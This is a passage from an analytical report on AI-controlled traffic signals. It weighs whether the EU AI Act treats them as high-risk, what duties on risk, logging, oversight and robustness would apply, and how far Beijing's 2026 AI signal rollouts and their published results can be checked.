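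A builder can argue that a faulty network does little harm. The equipment in the cabinet enforces the minimum greens, yellows and clearance times, and the conflict monitor stops crossing greens. The network can at worst request lawful phases at bad moments, and the city can switch back to a fixed-time plan. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) support this argument. They exclude systems that merely optimise how infrastructure runs, and they tell assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

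The counterargument is that the cabinet prevents only some of the harm. Lawful timing can still be dangerous if the lights switch too often or if drivers may turn left across fast oncoming traffic. SafeLight was built to reduce the left-turn risk. A gridlocked junction can also delay an ambulance.

The Commission's examples favour classifying these controllers as high-risk. Its list of high-risk road-traffic systems, which its web page *Critical Infrastructure* repeats, includes a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights in response. Another is a control system that exchanges data with road users. The Commission notes that a malfunction in such a system could cause gridlock, obstruct emergency services or make accidents more likely at busy junctions. A platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change is not high-risk.

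The two sides disagree about what counts as a failure. If it means giving conflicting traffic a green light at the same time, the hardware prevents the harm and the controller is not a safety component. But the hardware doesn't prevent harm from lawful but dangerous timing, if that also counts. For example, a pedestrian who has waited ten minutes may cross on red. The draft guidelines exclude components that guard solely against damage caused by third parties, and a builder could argue that the pedestrian is a third party. However, the accidents at busy junctions in the Commission's example also depend on how drivers react.

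The exclusion for efficiency systems does not apply when a failure would endanger people, so the case for high-risk status is stronger for a controller that chooses phases itself, as in Lemgo, than for the Ingolstadt design, in which the network only adjusts settings inside an existing signal program. An engineer can work out in advance the worst timing those settings allow.

The guidelines are not settled authority on this. The Commission published the draft in May, before the definition changed. The software company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the final version is due by the end of the year, but web searches in early December 2026 did not find it. The draft is also hard to reconcile with the recital. The Commission gives traffic's ability to function without the analytics platform as a reason to exclude it, whereas under the recital, being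 unnecessary is part of what makes something a safety component.

The draft also sets out the European Commission's view that a road-traffic system is high-risk only if its user is a road authority or transport operator that the member state has identified as a "critical entity" under a separate directive on resilience. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system would fall outside the category if another body ran it. The legal duties attached to identical controllers could therefore differ between a large city and a small town. A court might take a broader view, because the Act defines critical infrastructure by the assets an essential service needs, not by a list of operators.

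Critical entities do not have to tell their suppliers that they are classed as critical. They can instead write the high-risk requirements into the purchase contract. Residents may therefore be unable to find out whether the law covers the signals on their street.

### What the duties would mean at a junction

If a controller qualifies, most of the duties fall on its builder, whom the Act calls the provider. The city, as the deployer, has to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

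Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them through design where possible, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. At a junction, the risks would include a side street that never gets a green light, a blocked exit, a dead detector and false vehicle counts. A maximum wait set in the cabinet software would remove the side-street risk by design.

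The provider might also set a threshold, such as no more than one wait in 10,000 longer than three minutes when a fifth of the detectors have failed. By the statistical rule of three, showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 independent simulated waits, with none longer than three minutes. Drivers in the same queue wait together, so their waits are not independent and the simulation would need more of them. The Act leaves the thresholds to the provider, so an auditor would need to judge whether three minutes was a sensible limit as well as whether the controller met it.

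Under Article 12, the system must record events automatically, and the provider and the city must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The article states the purposes of the logs, such as tracing dangerous situations, but does not list what the logs for traffic signals must contain. A record of the phases alone would show that a side street waited four minutes. To find out why, an auditor would also need the controller's inputs, the phase it requested, any override by the safety logic and the version of the neural network that was running.

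A log can include the inputs without taking up much storage. A controller like the one in Lemgo, which had 18 inputs and decided every second, takes in about 1.6 million numbers a day. At four bytes each, that is 6 megabytes a day and a little over 1 gigabyte in six months.

Under Article 14, human oversight means that people can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Nobody can approve 86,400 decisions a day at one junction, so oversight has to work through limits, alerts and a switch that returns the junction to a tested plan. If a city has 100 learned junctions and each raises one false alarm a day, an operator who spends five minutes on each alarm will need more than eight hours a day to check them. Such oversight may be formally in place and still fail, particularly in towns like those near Lemgo, which had no expertise in artificial intelligence.

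Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider has to declare the system's level of accuracy and how it was measured. A signal phase isn't simply right or wrong, so the measure would have to be something like delay or waiting time. A provider could choose average vehicle delay, but in simulations by VivaCity's researchers, that measure would have favoured a controller that left pedestrians waiting for about 14 minutes. An auditor would want the longest wait on each approach and crossing, compared with a well-tuned conventional signal.

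Robustness means coping with errors and faults, if necessary through a backup. The Sim2Signal tests with broken and short-range detectors can be used to test this, and the false counts in Hennepin County can be used to test the cybersecurity requirement. The Act doesn't set a passing threshold for either. Technical standards were supposed to supply such details, but their delay is one of the reasons the European Union gives for postponing the duties.

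The provider checks its own compliance with these requirements. For systems under point 2 of Annex III, Article 43 prescribes an internal procedure without an outside assessor. Only the biometric systems in that annex may need one. The Act therefore doesn't require an outside audit before a learned controller is used on the street. National authorities can demand the documentation, logs and training data afterwards, so they could run most of the tests that earlier sections call for. Whether they run them depends on their staff and priorities.

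### What the public would be able to see

The Act gives the public rights over many high-risk systems, with three exceptions for critical infrastructure that the 2026 amendments left in place.

Article 49 requires providers of most Annex III systems to register them in an EU database that anyone can search. Systems under point 2 of the annex go on a national register instead, which the Act does not require to be public. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, except for systems under point 2. The amendments to Article 27 concern only a questionnaire template and the overlap with data-protection assessments. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, also with an exception for point 2.

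Residents lose little from the exception to the right to an explanation, because the right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a long red light would rarely count as one. The exception to the rights assessment matters more, because without it the city would have had to write down which groups the system affects and how it might harm them. These could include older people who need more time to cross, or residents of a street to which the controller tends to give too little green time.

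A provider can also avoid high-risk status for a system listed in Annex III by arguing under Article 6(3) that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The provider must then register the system in the EU database, and this rule has no exception for systems under point 2. The amendments kept the registration requirement but removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available from the database entry. The digital-rights network EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the cut will make it hard to track systems across member states.

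But McCann FitzGerald expects this route to be of little use for infrastructure, and the builder of a signal controller can argue more simply that the controller is not a safety component. If so, it does not fall under Annex III and the builder does not register it anywhere. The public record would then have the least information about the systems whose classification is most open to dispute.

### When the duties begin

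The duties for systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments, in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Road authorities are usually public, so the 2030 deadline applies to most existing signals.

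The exemption covers a type of system, not just a single unit. If a company lawfully sells its first controller in November 2027, it can keep selling the same unchanged type to other cities for 32 months before the duties apply. The Lemgo institute expects every junction with a learned controller to need its own trained network, and it is unclear from the amendments whether new weights in the same software count as a change of design.

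### Beijing's 2026 rollout

While Europe postponed its rules, Beijing installed AI-controlled signals at many more junctions than the German and British trials had. In June, Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reported that one system was running at 19 junctions in Haidian, in the north-west of the city. By late August, a different system was running at 62 junctions in Chaoyang, in the east, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). Shanghai's figures, from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026), are included for comparison.

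| Place | Junctions | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Haidian, Beijing | 19 | At 13 of them, speeds up about 21% and congestion index down about 19% |
| Chaoyang, Beijing | 62 | Delay at main junctions down 15% or more on average; stops on main roads down 25.2% |
| Shanghai | 360 | Average speeds up 12.9% |

None of the Beijing reports cited here mentions reinforcement learning. In Haidian, a large AI model analyses traffic volumes, queues and congestion from camera data. The system can produce about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds, and it lengthens a green by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. Gong (2026), in *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter*, names the company behind it as ZKBRAIN and describes the algorithms as proprietary. Beijing Daily's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) calls the project the city's first use of a large AI model for signal control.

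In Chaoyang, the supplier, Qianfang Technology, describes five cooperating "agents" for coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. These are programs with different jobs, whereas the agents in the Bristol experiment were learners stationed at separate junctions. The diagnostic agent looks for more than 30 kinds of event, including queues that spill back into other junctions. The optimising agent then writes a timing plan, and the control agent sends it to the signals. The system also holds traffic at upstream signals and releases it in batches to avoid overloading the next stretch of road. Some component of either system may have learned by reinforcement, but nothing in the published accounts suggests this.

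Timing plans are in principle easier to audit than a network that picks a new phase every few seconds, because a plan is a short table of settings that a city could save with the time it took effect. But an engineer reading a saved plan from Haidian would still not know why the system chose it over the other 199.

### What the Beijing figures leave out

The headline of the Haidian report pairs 19 junctions with a 19 per cent fall in congestion, but the article gives that figure only for the 13 junctions in the Sidaokou area. If congestion at the other six had not changed, the average fall across all 19 would be 13 per cent.

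The two Haidian results may also measure nearly the same thing. The report does not define its congestion index, but such indices often divide the actual travel time by the travel time on an empty road. If this one does, a 21 per cent rise in speed would by itself lower it by 17 per cent (1 − 1/1.21).

In Chaoyang, off-peak drivers who travel the length of Chaoyang Road and back pass 58 signals. According to Beijing Daily, they used to stop 18 or 19 times and now stop 7 or 8 times, a fall of about 60 per cent. For main roads in general, the fall is 25.2 per cent. Beijing Daily does not explain the difference, which could come from the time of day or the choice of road.

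From these accounts, an outsider cannot learn:

- **How the systems choose.** Neither account gives the objective. A system that minimises stops on a main road will make different choices from one that minimises everyone's delay.
- **What they replaced.** Beijing Daily contrasts the Haidian system with signals that keep the same timing all day, but does not identify the plan that ran at those 13 junctions or when engineers last updated it. In Chaoyang, police officers used to adjust signals by hand at busy times, so the old system was partly human. In Cambridge, the gain almost vanished when the comparison was with a recalibrated system.
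- **How anyone measured the change.** The reports give no dates, hours or comparison streets, and none names an outside evaluator.
- **What happens in a failure.** A commentary, The Beijing News' *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), warns that the Chaoyang system depends heavily on sensors and networks and needs a plan for people to take over. The published accounts do not mention such a plan, or any faults so far.
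- **Who waits longer.** There are no figures for side roads, pedestrians or cyclists.

The last omission could hide a large effect. Suppose 2,000 vehicles an hour use a main road and wait 40 seconds each at a junction, while 300 on the side street wait 50 seconds. A new plan cuts the main-road wait to 34 seconds and raises the side-street wait to 80. The city can truthfully report that main-road delay fell by 15 per cent, but total delay fell by only about 3 per cent, from 95,000 to 92,000 seconds, and side-street drivers wait 60 per cent longer. Holding traffic upstream creates the same problem, because it moves the delay to junctions that the figures may not include.

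More has been published about the signals in a third Beijing district, Tongzhou. *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, a summary from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes junctions that work separately in quiet periods, form green waves as traffic builds, and coordinate across the whole area at peak times. An observer could at least check whether the signals behave as described. But U4SSC's study of the same title (2026) is not an outside evaluation of the city's work, since its acknowledgements name an official of a Beijing municipal bureau among those who led it.

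A city could publish far more without revealing a supplier's algorithm. A junction with four phases and a 90-second cycle starts 3,840 greens a day. At that rate, a log of every green at all 62 Chaoyang junctions would have about 238,000 rows a day. Anyone could use it to find the longest red on each approach and compare it with the weeks before the new system. If the log included pedestrian signals, they could do the same for each crossing. Publishing the log a week late would make it less useful to anyone planning an attack. The log would not show how many people were waiting, so the city would also need to release its vehicle and pedestrian counts. Neither the EU AI Act nor anything in the Beijing reports requires a city to publish this data.
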